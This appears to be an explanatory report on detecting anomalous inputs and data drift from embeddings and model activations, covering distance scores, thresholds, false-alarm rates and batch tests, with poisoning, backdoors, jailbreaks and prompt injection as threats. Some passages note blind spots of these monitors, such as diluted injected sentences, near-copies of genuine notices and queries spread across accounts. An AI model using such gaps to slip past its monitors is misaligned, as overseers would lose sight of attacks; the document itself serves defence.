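# Anomaly and drift detection in embeddings and model activations

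## What does it mean to monitor a model's numbers instead of its text?

Anomaly detection means learning what normal data look like and flagging data that differ. Drift detection tests whether a stream of data as a whole has changed since an earlier period. Banks use both on card payments, and network engineers use both on traffic. In AI systems, the data can be the lists of numbers that a model computes from text. A search system stores one list for each passage, and a language model computes many more as it processes a prompt.

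People usually monitor an AI system for misuse or tampering by reading its input and output text. Monitoring the model's numbers instead means checking whether they resemble those that ordinary text produces, which doesn't require listing in advance what bad text contains.

### From a text to an embedding

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image so that similar items lie close together. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) gives the example of "cat", which lies closer to "dog" than to "car" even though it shares more letters with "car". Embeddings usually contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers.

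Google's current embedding model, described in *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026), works in four steps. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, then computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token, taking into account the tokens on both sides of it. The model averages these vectors into one. Finally, a multiplication turns the average into the embedding, which has 3,072 numbers.

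Closeness comes from training. Each training example pairs a query with a passage that suits it, and often adds a "hard negative", a tempting passage that does not. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(q, p)/τ) ]

Here q is the query's embedding and p⁺ is the correct passage's embedding. The sum runs over the correct passage, the hard negative and the passages belonging to other queries in the same batch. The constant τ controls how heavily the loss weights wrong passages that are close to the query. The loss falls as the query's embedding moves towards that of its own passage and away from the others.

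The function "sim" is cosine similarity:

sim(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors position by position, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling every number in one of the vectors leaves the result at 0.96, because only direction counts. In Google's developer guide *Embeddings*, the scale runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the greatest similarity. One exercise in the guide compares "What is the meaning of life?" with "What is the purpose of existence?" and with a question about baking a cake. A good model should place the first two closest together.

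A monitor that reads only embeddings misses whatever information the embeddings leave out. Similarity between embeddings depends more on subject than on stance. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports that texts within one domain typically have cosine similarities within 0.05 to 0.10 of each other, even when they express opposite sentiments. A forged notice that reverses a company's refund policy may therefore have an embedding very close to that of the real notice. Averaging token vectors also dilutes the effect of a short sentence. A 20-token sentence supplies only 4% of the vectors in a 500-token passage, though it can influence the others too. Google also silently cuts off inputs longer than 8,192 tokens, so text past that point has no effect on the embedding.

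### Vector databases and retrieval

A vector database stores embeddings and returns the entries closest to a query. To fill one, an operator splits documents into chunks. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) estimates that a scientific paper of 7,000 to 15,000 tokens might yield 10 to 30 chunks. The embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, which the database stores with the original text and metadata such as the source address and timestamp. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats this layout as standard.

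The simplest search compares the query's embedding with every stored one and keeps the k best matches, where the operator chooses k. This becomes too slow for large collections, and no exact method is faster for long vectors, as Douze, Johnson and colleagues explain in *The Faiss library* (2024), a paper on Meta's open-source search software. Most systems therefore use approximate search, which examines only a promising part of the collection and sometimes misses a true neighbour. Many also scale every vector to length 1 beforehand. The squared straight-line distance between two such vectors equals 2 − 2 sim(x, y), so the nearest neighbours by distance are also the nearest by cosine.

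Douze and colleagues describe an "embedding contract" between the embedding model and the index. The model has to make distances meaningful for the task, and the index has to find the nearest vectors accurately. The contract does not cover who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a language model to the end of this search. As *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking and Hybrid Retrieval* (2026) describes, the system embeds the user's question, fetches the k closest passages, joins them to the question in one prompt and has the model write an answer from it. The operator, or anyone else who can get a document into the store, can therefore change what the model draws on without retraining it.

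### Activations, and who can read them

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the current vector for every token, adds an update to it and passes the result to the next layer. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Activations are the numbers a model computes in these internal layers while it processes an input.

A model's activations are far more numerous than the numbers in an embedding. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) describes a small open model that has 24 layers and uses 768 numbers per token, so a 500-token passage produces about 9.2 million numbers at the layers' outputs. Averaging and projection then produce a single list of 768 numbers. A language model that writes text has similar layers and computes new activations for each token it adds.

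A model's intermediate numbers, called activations, can carry information about how it is handling a request, which the finished text may not reveal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process, whatever that process is. They recorded activations while a model processed trusted prompts and fitted detectors to the recordings.

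Embeddings are much easier to access than activations. An embedding service returns them to its customers, and a vector database already stores them. Activations exist only briefly, on the machine that runs the model, so a monitor has to copy them during the computation. Who can do that depends on how the developer released the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes openly released weights (the model's learned parameters) from a hosted model that customers reach through an API. A company that runs open weights on its own servers can read every layer. A company that rents a hosted model normally gets back only text, perhaps with some token probabilities, and depends on the provider for anything deeper. It could run the same text through an open model and monitor that model's activations,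 but these would describe the text, not how the rented model processed it.

### Known to be bad, or merely unusual

A content filter looks for known kinds of bad text. It may be a list of rules or a guard model, which is a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Either way, someone first had to decide what counts as bad and collect examples. An anomaly detector gets only a reference set of examples taken to be normal. It gives each new item an anomaly score, which measures how far the item departs from that set. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an item lies from the reference set's average in units of the set's spread.

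Computer security researchers have argued for decades over whether to look for abnormal behavior or known attacks. In 1987 Dorothy Denning proposed detecting intruders by their abnormal use of a machine. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) agree that matching known attack signatures always lags behind new attacks, since nobody can write a signature until the attack exists. But they object that researchers applied Denning's premise to networks without checking it. Malicious network traffic often looks normal, and unusual traffic is often harmless.

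An ordinary email inbox contains all four combinations.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | A colleague confirms Tuesday's meeting. Filter and detector both let it through, rightly. | A phishing message copies the bank's routine password notice. A filter trained on phishing can flag it; the anomaly detector misses it. |
| **Unusual** | An aunt sends a birthday poem in Icelandic. The filter lets it through; the anomaly detector raises a false alarm. | A new scam hides its link in a knitting pattern. The filter has no example of this and misses it; the anomaly detector can flag it. |

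The table makes filters look slightly better than they are, because they also raise false alarms when harmless text resembles something forbidden, as when a nurse asks which dose of a drug is lethal. Their typical mistake, though, is to miss new kinds of harm, whereas anomaly detectors tend to miss harm that looks routine and to stop innocent people who are doing something unusual.

An engineer chooses separately whether a monitor reads numbers or text and whether it detects anomalies. A probe, for example, is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to read a property from activations. It works on numbers but needs examples of what it is meant to catch, so it belongs with the filters. A script that flags emails with an unusual mix of characters is an anomaly detector, even though it never uses an embedding. If a probe performs well, that is evidence that reading activations is useful,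 but not that a monitor can learn from normal data alone.

Gates and Taylor list further assumptions that apply almost unchanged to AI systems. One is that clean reference data are available; if the data already contain attacks, the detector learns to treat them as normal. Another is that traffic stays the same over time. They also point out that what counts as "malicious" depends on the site, since a military network may forbid file-sharing that a university regards as everyday use. Similarly, a question about explosives that is routine for a mining company's assistant would be alarming in a homework app.

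### What an attacker, or an ordinary week, can change

Four threats matter most for this kind of monitoring:

- Poisoned documents are passages that an attacker plants in a store so that a RAG system retrieves them and repeats a falsehood or follows an instruction.
- A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a certain trigger is present, such as a particular phrase.
- A jailbreak is a prompt that a user words so as to get around the restrictions on a model's output.
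- Prompt injection uses untrusted text, joined to a developer's trusted prompt, to override the developer's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document or web page that the model processes, instead of from the user.

Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" only for attacks on training, and call tampering with documents that a model consults later "resource control". This report uses "poisoning" more broadly, to mean planting data so that a system later learns or retrieves what an attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues also point out that many attacks on deployed language models work because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so text in a retrieved passage can function as a command.

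Jailbreaks arrive in the inputs, poisoned documents change the stored data, and backdoors are in the model itself. Indirect prompt injection can come through the stored data or directly from a live web page.

Each of these places also changes for innocent reasons. An accountant's chatbot gets different questions in tax season than in July, and a new product line adds fifty manuals to the store. Statisticians use two terms here, neither of which implies an attack. A distribution shift is a change in the make-up of the data between the reference period and now. An out-of-distribution (OOD) item is a single item unlike the data on which a model or detector was fitted.

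Changes to the model are the most disruptive because they can change every number while the texts stay the same. Google tells customers who switch from its previous embedding model to the current one that the embeddings are incompatible and that they must embed all their existing data again. A detector fitted to the old embeddings would produce meaningless scores on the new ones. Google also recommends consistently putting a short task description before each text, so an engineer who edits that description changes the embeddings without changing any document. One precaution is to keep a few hundred fixed texts and embed them again at intervals. If their embeddings move by more than rounding error, the cause is in the model or its settings rather than in the users or the store.

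### Measuring how well a detector works

Somebody has to set a threshold to turn an anomaly score into an alarm. The detection rate is the share of bad items the detector flags at that threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of good items it flags.

Suppose a detector gives four bad items the scores 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five good items the scores 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0. If it flags every score of 5 or above, it catches three of the four bad items (a 75% detection rate) and wrongly flags one of the five good ones (a 20% false-positive rate). Lowering the threshold to 3 catches every bad item but doubles the false-positive rate to 40%.

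AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold changes. It summarises performance over all thresholds and equals the chance that a random bad item scores higher than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, four bad items and five good ones make 20 pairs. The bad items with scores of 9 and 8 each score higher than all five good items, the one with 6 scores higher than four, and the one with 3 scores higher than three. The bad item therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

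A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable as an alarm, because attacks are usually rare. If 100 of 100,000 requests are attacks, a detector with a 75% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate catches 75 attacks and raises 999 false alarms, so about one alarm in fourteen is real. Gates and Taylor listed the belief that false-alarm rates above 1% are acceptable among the assumptions their field should question.

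## How is one item scored as unusual?

A single number is simple to score. If a bakery sells 200 loaves on an average day, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 20, then a day with 260 sales is three standard deviations above average. An embedding has hundreds of numbers, so its score has to combine hundreds of these distances into one.

### The Mahalanobis distance

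When the numbers are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis distance divides each departure from the mean by its standard deviation, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root:

D(x) = √[ ((x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + … + ((x_d − μ_d)/σ_d)² ]

Suppose the reference set has its mean at (0, 0) and standard deviations of 3 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The point (3, 0) scores 3/3 = 1. The point (0, 1.5) is half as far from the mean in straight-line distance, but it scores 1.5/0.5 = 3 because reference items often lie 3 units from the mean along the first axis and almost never lie 1.5 units from it along the second.

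If the numbers are correlated, the score also has to account for the correlation. Suppose two numbers each have a mean of 0 and a variance (squared standard deviation) of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Checking each number separately would not distinguish the point (1, 1) from (1, −1), but the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal through (1, 1) and only 0.1 along the diagonal through (1, −1). The score is the square root of a point's squared length divided by the variance along its diagonal. Both points have a squared length of 2, so (1, 1) scores √(2/1.9) = 1.03 and (1, −1) scores √(2/0.1) = 4.47.

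The general formula does this turning automatically:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) = Σᵢ yᵢ²/λᵢ

On the left, Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of the variance of each number and the covariance of each pair. On the right, yᵢ is the item's departure along the i-th turned axis, or principal component, and λᵢ is the reference set's variance along that axis. If the reference data follow a bell curve in many dimensions, the logarithm of the probability density at x is a constant minus D²/2, so sorting items by distance also sorts them by how improbable they are.

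Lee and colleagues (2018) applied this score to neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They took a network that sorts small photos into ten classes and computed the mean activations for each class, plus one covariance matrix shared by all ten. A new image's score was its distance to the nearest class mean. They tested the score on photos of house numbers, which belong to none of the classes. At a threshold that accepted 95% of photos from the ten classes, the plain score flagged 54.5% of the house numbers. Detection rose to 96.4% when they also altered each image slightly before scoring it and combined the scores from many layers. They used a small classifier to set the layer weights, so that version isn't purely a model of normal data.

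Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, clarified why dividing by the variance helps so much by splitting the sum into components. Their network produced 512 numbers per image. A simple classifier sorted 94.1% of photos correctly using only the nine components with the largest variance, and 20.5% using the other 503. The 503 small components were better for detecting house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.94, as good as the full score. The nine large ones gave 0.88, slightly below the 0.89 of ordinary straight-line distance. Normal photos hardly vary along the 503 small components, so even a small deviation there stands out.

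Kamoi and Kobayashi also tried a single mean for all the photos, without class labels, and again got 0.94. That version suits text, which rarely has class labels.

### When there are too few reference examples

The embeddings of 500 passages, at 768 numbers each, vary around their mean in at most 499 independent directions. In the remaining 269 or more, the sample variance is zero, so the covariance matrix has no inverse and the formula divides by zero. The same happens with two points on a sheet of paper, which show no spread at right angles to the line through them, however widely the population spreads.

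The division becomes possible once the examples outnumber the dimensions, but it is still unreliable. A covariance matrix for 768 numbers has 295,296 separate entries to estimate. *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2004) shows that the largest sample variances are too large and the smallest too small. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are four examples per dimension, the sample variances run from roughly 0.25 to 2.25. Along the direction with the smallest sample variance, an ordinary new item then adds four times as much to the squared distance as it should.

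The crudest remedy is a diagonal covariance, which keeps each number's own variance and sets every correlation to zero. It needs only 768 estimates and is invertible if every number varies. But in the earlier example, it gives (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same score. Ledoit and Wolf warn that a structure chosen for convenience can produce an estimate that bears little resemblance to the true covariance.

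Another remedy is to keep only the principal components with the largest variance, which can be estimated fairly well even from a small sample. This discards the low-variance components that Kamoi and Kobayashi's detector depended on. Also measuring each item's distance from the space spanned by the kept components can recover part of the lost information. *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) lists this distance among the early standard anomaly scores.

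Ledoit and Wolf's own remedy, shrinkage, keeps every direction and pulls all the variances towards their average:

λᵢ* = ρ m + (1 − ρ) λᵢ

Here m is the average variance and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the amount of shrinkage. The best ρ is b²/(a² + b²), where b² is the expected squared error of the sample covariance matrix and a² is the squared distance between the true matrix and one with variance m in every direction. A noisier sample therefore gets more shrinkage. Both a² and b² are unknown in practice, so Ledoit and Wolf estimate them from the data and prove that, in large samples, the estimates work as well as the true values. In their simulations, the theory already described the results well with 20 examples of 20 variables.

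Shrinkage reduces false alarms in low-variance directions, but it also lowers the scores of real anomalies there. In the earlier example, the standard deviations of 3 and 0.5 correspond to variances of 9 and 0.25, with an average of 4.625. Shrinkage with ρ = 0.1 changes these variances to 8.56 and 0.69. The point (3, 0) still scores about 1, but the score of (0, 1.5) drops from 3 to 1.8. *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2012) describes a later refinement that adjusts each variance by a different amount. The simple formula gives most of the benefit of this refinement when examples are scarce relative to dimensions or the true variances are similar. Embedding variances are often very unequal, so the refinement may be worth the extra work when the reference set is large.

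Many engineers add a small constant to every variance. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) do this for their Mahalanobis detector in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*.

### Scores for data without a single centre

Embeddings of recipes, contracts and bug reports form three groups rather than a single bell curve, and their overall mean may lie in the empty space between the groups. An unusual item near that mean has a small Mahalanobis distance, so it is scored as normal.

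Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this by not using a mean. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every vector to length 1 and scores a new item by its distance to the k-th nearest reference item. If k is above 1, a single stray reference item can't make a new item near it look normal. Vector databases already perform this kind of search, so computing the score there takes little extra computation.

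It fails when some groups are tighter than others. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, drew 400 loosely scattered points, 100 tightly packed ones and one outlier just outside the tight group. If the outlier is closer to the tight group than the scattered points are to one another, no distance threshold can flag it without flagging the 400 as well. Password-reset notices and legal memos could easily form two such groups. Their local outlier factor compares each point with its own surroundings instead:

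1. For each item o, find its k-distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour.
2. Define the reachability distance from p to o as the larger of o's k-distance and the actual distance between them. This smooths out chance differences among very close points.
3. Define the density at p as 1 divided by the average reachability distance from p to its k nearest neighbours.
4. Divide the average density at those neighbours by the density at p.

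Suppose the average reachability distance is 0.6 for p and 0.2 for each of its neighbours. Their densities are then 1.67 and 5, and p's factor is the ratio 5/1.67, or 3. For an item deep inside a group, the factor is close to 1, however loose the group is. Duplicates, which are common in document stores because footers repeat, break the formula, since an item with at least k exact copies has infinite density. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions. A clump of more than k similar anomalies is a harder problem, because its members are one another's neighbours and all look normal.

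An isolation forest measures how quickly random cuts separate an item from the rest. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, credits it to Liu, Ting and Zhou, who introduced it in 2008. The algorithm draws a random subsample, picks one of the numbers in the vectors at random, cuts at a random value between that number's minimum and maximum, and repeats on each side until every item is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. It builds many such trees. If E[h(x)] is the average number of cuts on the path to x, the score is

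s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c)

where c is the average path length to expect for a subsample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 items. An item that takes 10.2 cuts on average scores 0.5, and one that takes only 4 scores 0.76.

Because the forest makes every cut at right angles to an axis, it can score empty regions as normal. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, generated two groups of points around (0, 10) and (10, 0). The forest also gave low anomaly scores near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there were no data, because the cuts through the two groups cross there. Hariri and colleagues fix this by cutting at random slopes. The forest also has difficulty in high dimensions. In an experiment in *CFOF* (2019) with 10,000 dimensions, its score was almost independent of an item's distance from the mean. How much this affects an embedding of 768 numbers depends on how many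 directions the data vary in. Pelletier proves that the method finds geometrically isolated points but calls its statistical properties "little understood".

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the reference set. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, look for a simple region that a new normal item will fall outside with a probability chosen in advance. The function

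f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ

is positive inside the region and negative outside it. The kernel k measures similarity to a reference item xᵢ, training sets the weights αᵢ, most of which can be zero, and ρ here is a cutoff unrelated to shrinkage. The usual trouble is the kernel's width, meaning how fast similarity fades with distance. A narrow kernel puts a small island around each reference item and rejects most new ones. With a wide kernel, the region becomes a blob that takes in the gaps between groups. Without known anomalies, it is hard to tell which width is right.

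### Two scores built on neural networks

A normalizing flow is a neural network in which every step is reversible. Training adjusts it until the reference data, after passing through it, follow a standard bell curve with no correlations. The density of a new item is then

log p(x) = log N(g(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where g(x) is the network's output, N is the standard bell curve's density and J(x) is the matrix of the network's derivatives at x. The last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around the item. Low density means a high anomaly score.

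Flows can fit far more complicated shapes than one bell curve, but density is an unreliable score. Barkley and colleagues reproduce an earlier result for a diffusion model, another kind of network that learns a distribution. The model was trained on small photos, and the anomalies were again house numbers. The AUROC was 0.091, so the model gave the house number a higher likelihood than the photo in about nine out of ten comparisons.

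In many dimensions, most data lie far from the point of highest density. For 768 independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, density peaks at the origin, but almost every random draw lands about √768, or 28, units away. Likewise, an ordinary item in 768 dimensions has a Mahalanobis distance of about 28. An item that scores 5 is extremely unusual, but an upper threshold lets it pass, so careful monitoring flags scores that are too low as well as too high.

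Scores based on sparse autoencoders are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector of activations as a weighted sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands, many of which people can match to a topic or a turn of phrase. The monitor lists every feature that was active for any item in the reference set, then counts how many of a new item's active features are not on the list. A reviewer can look up the features that caused an alarm.

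Counting features absent from the reference set can flag ordinary texts that contain rare but harmless features. If 2,000 features each appear independently in one ordinary text out of 10,000, a reference set of 5,000 texts will miss about 1,200 of them, and about 11% of new ordinary texts will contain at least one of those missed features. Long texts raise the count further because they activate more features. The method also gives a score of zero to an attack that combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way.

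### The detector or the features?

All these scores depend on vectors from another model. Barkley and colleagues tested how much the choice of score still matters when that model is good. They compared the Mahalanobis distance with ReSCOPED, a more elaborate score that uses a small diffusion model to measure how density changes around an item. One task was to distinguish film review sentences from other kinds of text. With activations from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.939 and ReSCOPED had 0.764. With the larger Qwen3-4B, the figures were 0.951 and 0.949. On a difficult image benchmark, the gap shrank from 0.093 to 0.005 as the model grew.

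The scores converged on film reviews mostly because the weaker one improved. Mahalanobis hardly improved with model size there, and it had already reached 0.965 with BERT, a much older language model. With BERT, by contrast, ReSCOPED was the better score on a set of requests to a virtual assistant but much the worse on film reviews.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found that a detector's performance depends heavily on the classifier it is paired with. The study tested 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers that had the same architecture and training images but different training methods. The kind of anomaly explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the interaction between classifier and detector explained another 21%, far more than the classifier or the detector alone. The detector with the best average ranked only about fifth on a typical classifier.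 Several leading detectors relied on quirks of standard training and lost accuracy when the training changed, whereas scores based on distances or feature statistics were steadier.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Krumpl and colleagues held the model's size fixed, so they couldn't observe the convergence that Barkley and colleagues found with larger models. Barkley and colleagues tried only two scores, both computed from the geometry of the vectors. Two thirds of the detectors in Krumpl and colleagues' study use the classifier's outputs, which an embedding store doesn't have.

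Other recent work on images supports both points. In one experiment in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026), which kept the architecture fixed, detection got worse when the network had been trained to be robust to tampered images. The paper attributes this to poorer features. *SABRE* (2026) reports that when researchers moved from everyday photos to medical tissue, detectors based on a model's confidence scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank normal tissue as more anomalous than real outliers. Density-based detectors stayed reliable. An engineer monitoring embeddings therefore probably gains more from a better embedding model than from a more sophisticated distance measure. The combination still needs to be tested on the operator's own data, because a bad match can do worse than chance.

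### Setting the threshold

A raw score of 31 can only be interpreted by comparing it with the scores of ordinary items. The reference items' own scores are a poor basis for comparison because the detector has already adapted to those items. For example, suppose 1,000 reference items with 768 numbers each are drawn from a normal distribution, and the detector uses the plain sample covariance. The reference items have an average squared distance of about 767, while new items from the same source average about 3,340. A threshold based on the reference items' scores would therefore flag practically every new item.

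The remedy is to hold some normal items out of the fitting and score them afterwards. When data are scarce, an engineer can instead score each item against all the others, which is called leave-one-out scoring. Nearest-neighbour methods need to exclude the item being scored anyway, because it would otherwise be its own nearest neighbour at distance zero. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a procedure in which the analyst computes each reference item's distance to its k-th neighbour and, for a 1% false-positive rate, sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those distances.

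Setting the threshold from held-out scores of normal items limits the false-alarm rate, a guarantee that statisticians call conformal. Suppose there are 999 held-out scores and the threshold is the 990th smallest. If a new normal item comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. In general, for n held-out scores and a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve, and the detector doesn't have to be good. Even a detector that assigned random scores would have the same guarantee, because it limits false alarms but not missed attacks.

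The 1% false-positive rate is also an average over possible held-out sets. With 999 held-out scores, the true rate will usually lie between 0.7% and 1.3%. With 99, the threshold has to be the highest score, and the true rate will be 3% or more about one time in twenty. Leave-one-out scores behave similarly in practice, but the exact argument doesn't apply to them.

The threshold is reliable only if new data resembles the old. When tax season changes what customers ask, the 1% false-alarm rate no longer holds. A subtler mistake is to split one manual's chunks between the fitting set and the held-out set. The held-out chunks then get unusually low anomaly scores, so the threshold is set too low and the next new manual triggers many false alarms. Holding out whole documents prevents this.

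### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

In the earlier example, with one attack per 1,000 requests, about one alarm in fourteen was real. That share is much lower when attacks are rarer. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate catches 95 of the 100 attacks in a million inputs, but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, reviewers need about 336 hours to find the 95 attacks.

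The general formula is

P(attack | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. When π is tiny, f matters far more than d. Raising detection from 95% to 100% adds five real alarms per million inputs, while halving the false-positive rate removes 5,000 false ones. Lee and colleagues' 96.4% detection rate went with a 5% false-positive rate, a common convention in research on image classifiers. On this traffic it would mean about 50,000 false alarms.

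For half the alarms to be real at 95% detection, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Guaranteeing a rate that low with the ranking argument requires at least about 10,500 held-out normal items. An operator also rarely knows π, and a threshold that gives a tolerable share of false alarms during an attack campaign may give too high a share in a quiet month.

A second, slower check on the flagged items helps a great deal. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real ones, about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. That calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but their mistakes are often related. For example, both may flag a harmless birthday poem because it is in Icelandic.

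## How is a change across many inputs noticed?

Suppose a new group of users sends 1% of a service's requests, and each of their requests scores two standard deviations higher than it otherwise would. About one ordinary input in 44 scores at least two standard deviations above the mean, so such a score is not unusual. Among 10,000 inputs, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flags about 37 of the 100 shifted ones, along with 99 ordinary ones. A reviewer who reads those alarms one at a time notices little except that there are more of them.

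The change is easier to find in the average. Shifting 1% of inputs by two standard deviations moves the mean by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The average of n inputs has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so even a shift this small stands out once n is large enough. A one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of noticing the shift (its power) needs

n = [(1.645 + 1.282) / 0.02]² ≈ 21,400 inputs

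A bell-curve variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time and by more than 1.282 standard deviations 10% of the time. A service with 1,000 requests a day needs three weeks to collect that many inputs, and one with a million a day needs half an hour. Halving the share of shifted inputs quadruples the number required. The formula applies when the operator knows the old mean exactly. If the operator estimates it from a reference sample as large as the new one, both samples have to be twice as big.

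Some changes are easier to detect by testing something other than the mean. In this example, the share of inputs above the 1% threshold rises to 1.36%, and a test that counts them needs only about 7,400 inputs. But if every input moved by 0.02 instead, the counting test would need nearly 300,000. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of change to expect has to choose between a test that is sensitive to one kind and a test that covers many.

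### Comparing two batches

A two-sample test measures how much a new batch differs from a reference batch, then calculates how often a difference that large would arise by chance if both came from the same source.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as one position in an embedding or one anomaly score. For every value x, it compares the share of each batch that is at or below x, and it takes the largest gap:

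D = maxₓ |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

If the reference values are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the new ones are 3, 4, 5 and 6, half the reference values are at or below 2 but none of the new ones are, so D is 0.5. The test responds to changes in spread and shape as well as in the mean.

An embedding of 768 numbers needs 768 such tests. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate, about 38 will raise an alarm when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% no matter how the numbers are correlated. It also makes each test less sensitive. With 1,000 items in each batch, the gap needed to trigger an alarm grows from 0.061 to 0.102. Engineers can reduce the number of tests by compressing the vectors first. *Failing Loudly* (2018) compared ways of doing this before testing for a shift.

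As with single items, checking each position separately misses how the numbers vary together. The correlation between two positions could change from 0.9 in one month to −0.9 in another without any of the tests detecting it.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors and so can detect that change. Like a one-class support vector machine, it measures similarity with a kernel, usually k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), where σ is the kernel's width. Then

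MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The first average runs over pairs of different items within the new batch, the second over pairs within the reference batch, and the third over pairs with one item from each. If both batches come from one source, items resemble the other batch as much as their own, and MMD² is close to zero. For example, if one batch contains the numbers 0 and 1, the other contains 3 and 4, and σ = 1, then the similarity within each batch is 0.607, the average similarity across them is 0.040, and MMD² is 1.13.

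To set the alarm threshold, the engineer pools the two batches, splits the pool at random into two new batches and recomputes the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²), repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the original batches really differ, their MMD² should exceed 95% of the values from the random splits. The kernel width, σ, is often set to the median distance between pairs of reference items.

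A third method trains a classifier to tell old data from new:

1. Label the reference items 0 and the new items 1.
2. Train a classifier on half of each batch.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.

If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are meaningless, so a classifier trained to predict them should be about 50% accurate. With 1,000 held-out items, half from each batch, accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. The classifier learns which combination of numbers has changed, and the new items it identifies most confidently are a good place for a reviewer to start.

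Holding out half the data is essential. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, randomly split ordinary prompts into groups of 300 and 200, so there was no real difference to find. A classifier given 768 numbers per prompt still told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on the prompts it had trained on, but its AUROC on held-out prompts was 0.53, close to guessing.

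### Testing prompts in batches

In a model extraction attack, the attacker sends a hosted model many queries and trains a copy on the answers. Batch tests suit this problem because any single query could have come from a customer. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that embeds incoming queries, computes the batch's average MMD against several batches of past benign queries, and compares the result with a threshold set from benign traffic alone. The paper measures the false-positive rate on benign queries that weren't used to set the threshold, and evaluates the detector on benign, hostile and mixed batches.

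An attack is harder to detect in a batch that also contains ordinary queries. If a share p of the batch comes from the attacker, the true MMD² is p² times its value for a batch made up entirely of attack queries. With 10% attack queries, it is only 1% of that value. Grouping queries by account or network address before testing can raise p considerably, unless the attacker has spread the queries over many accounts.

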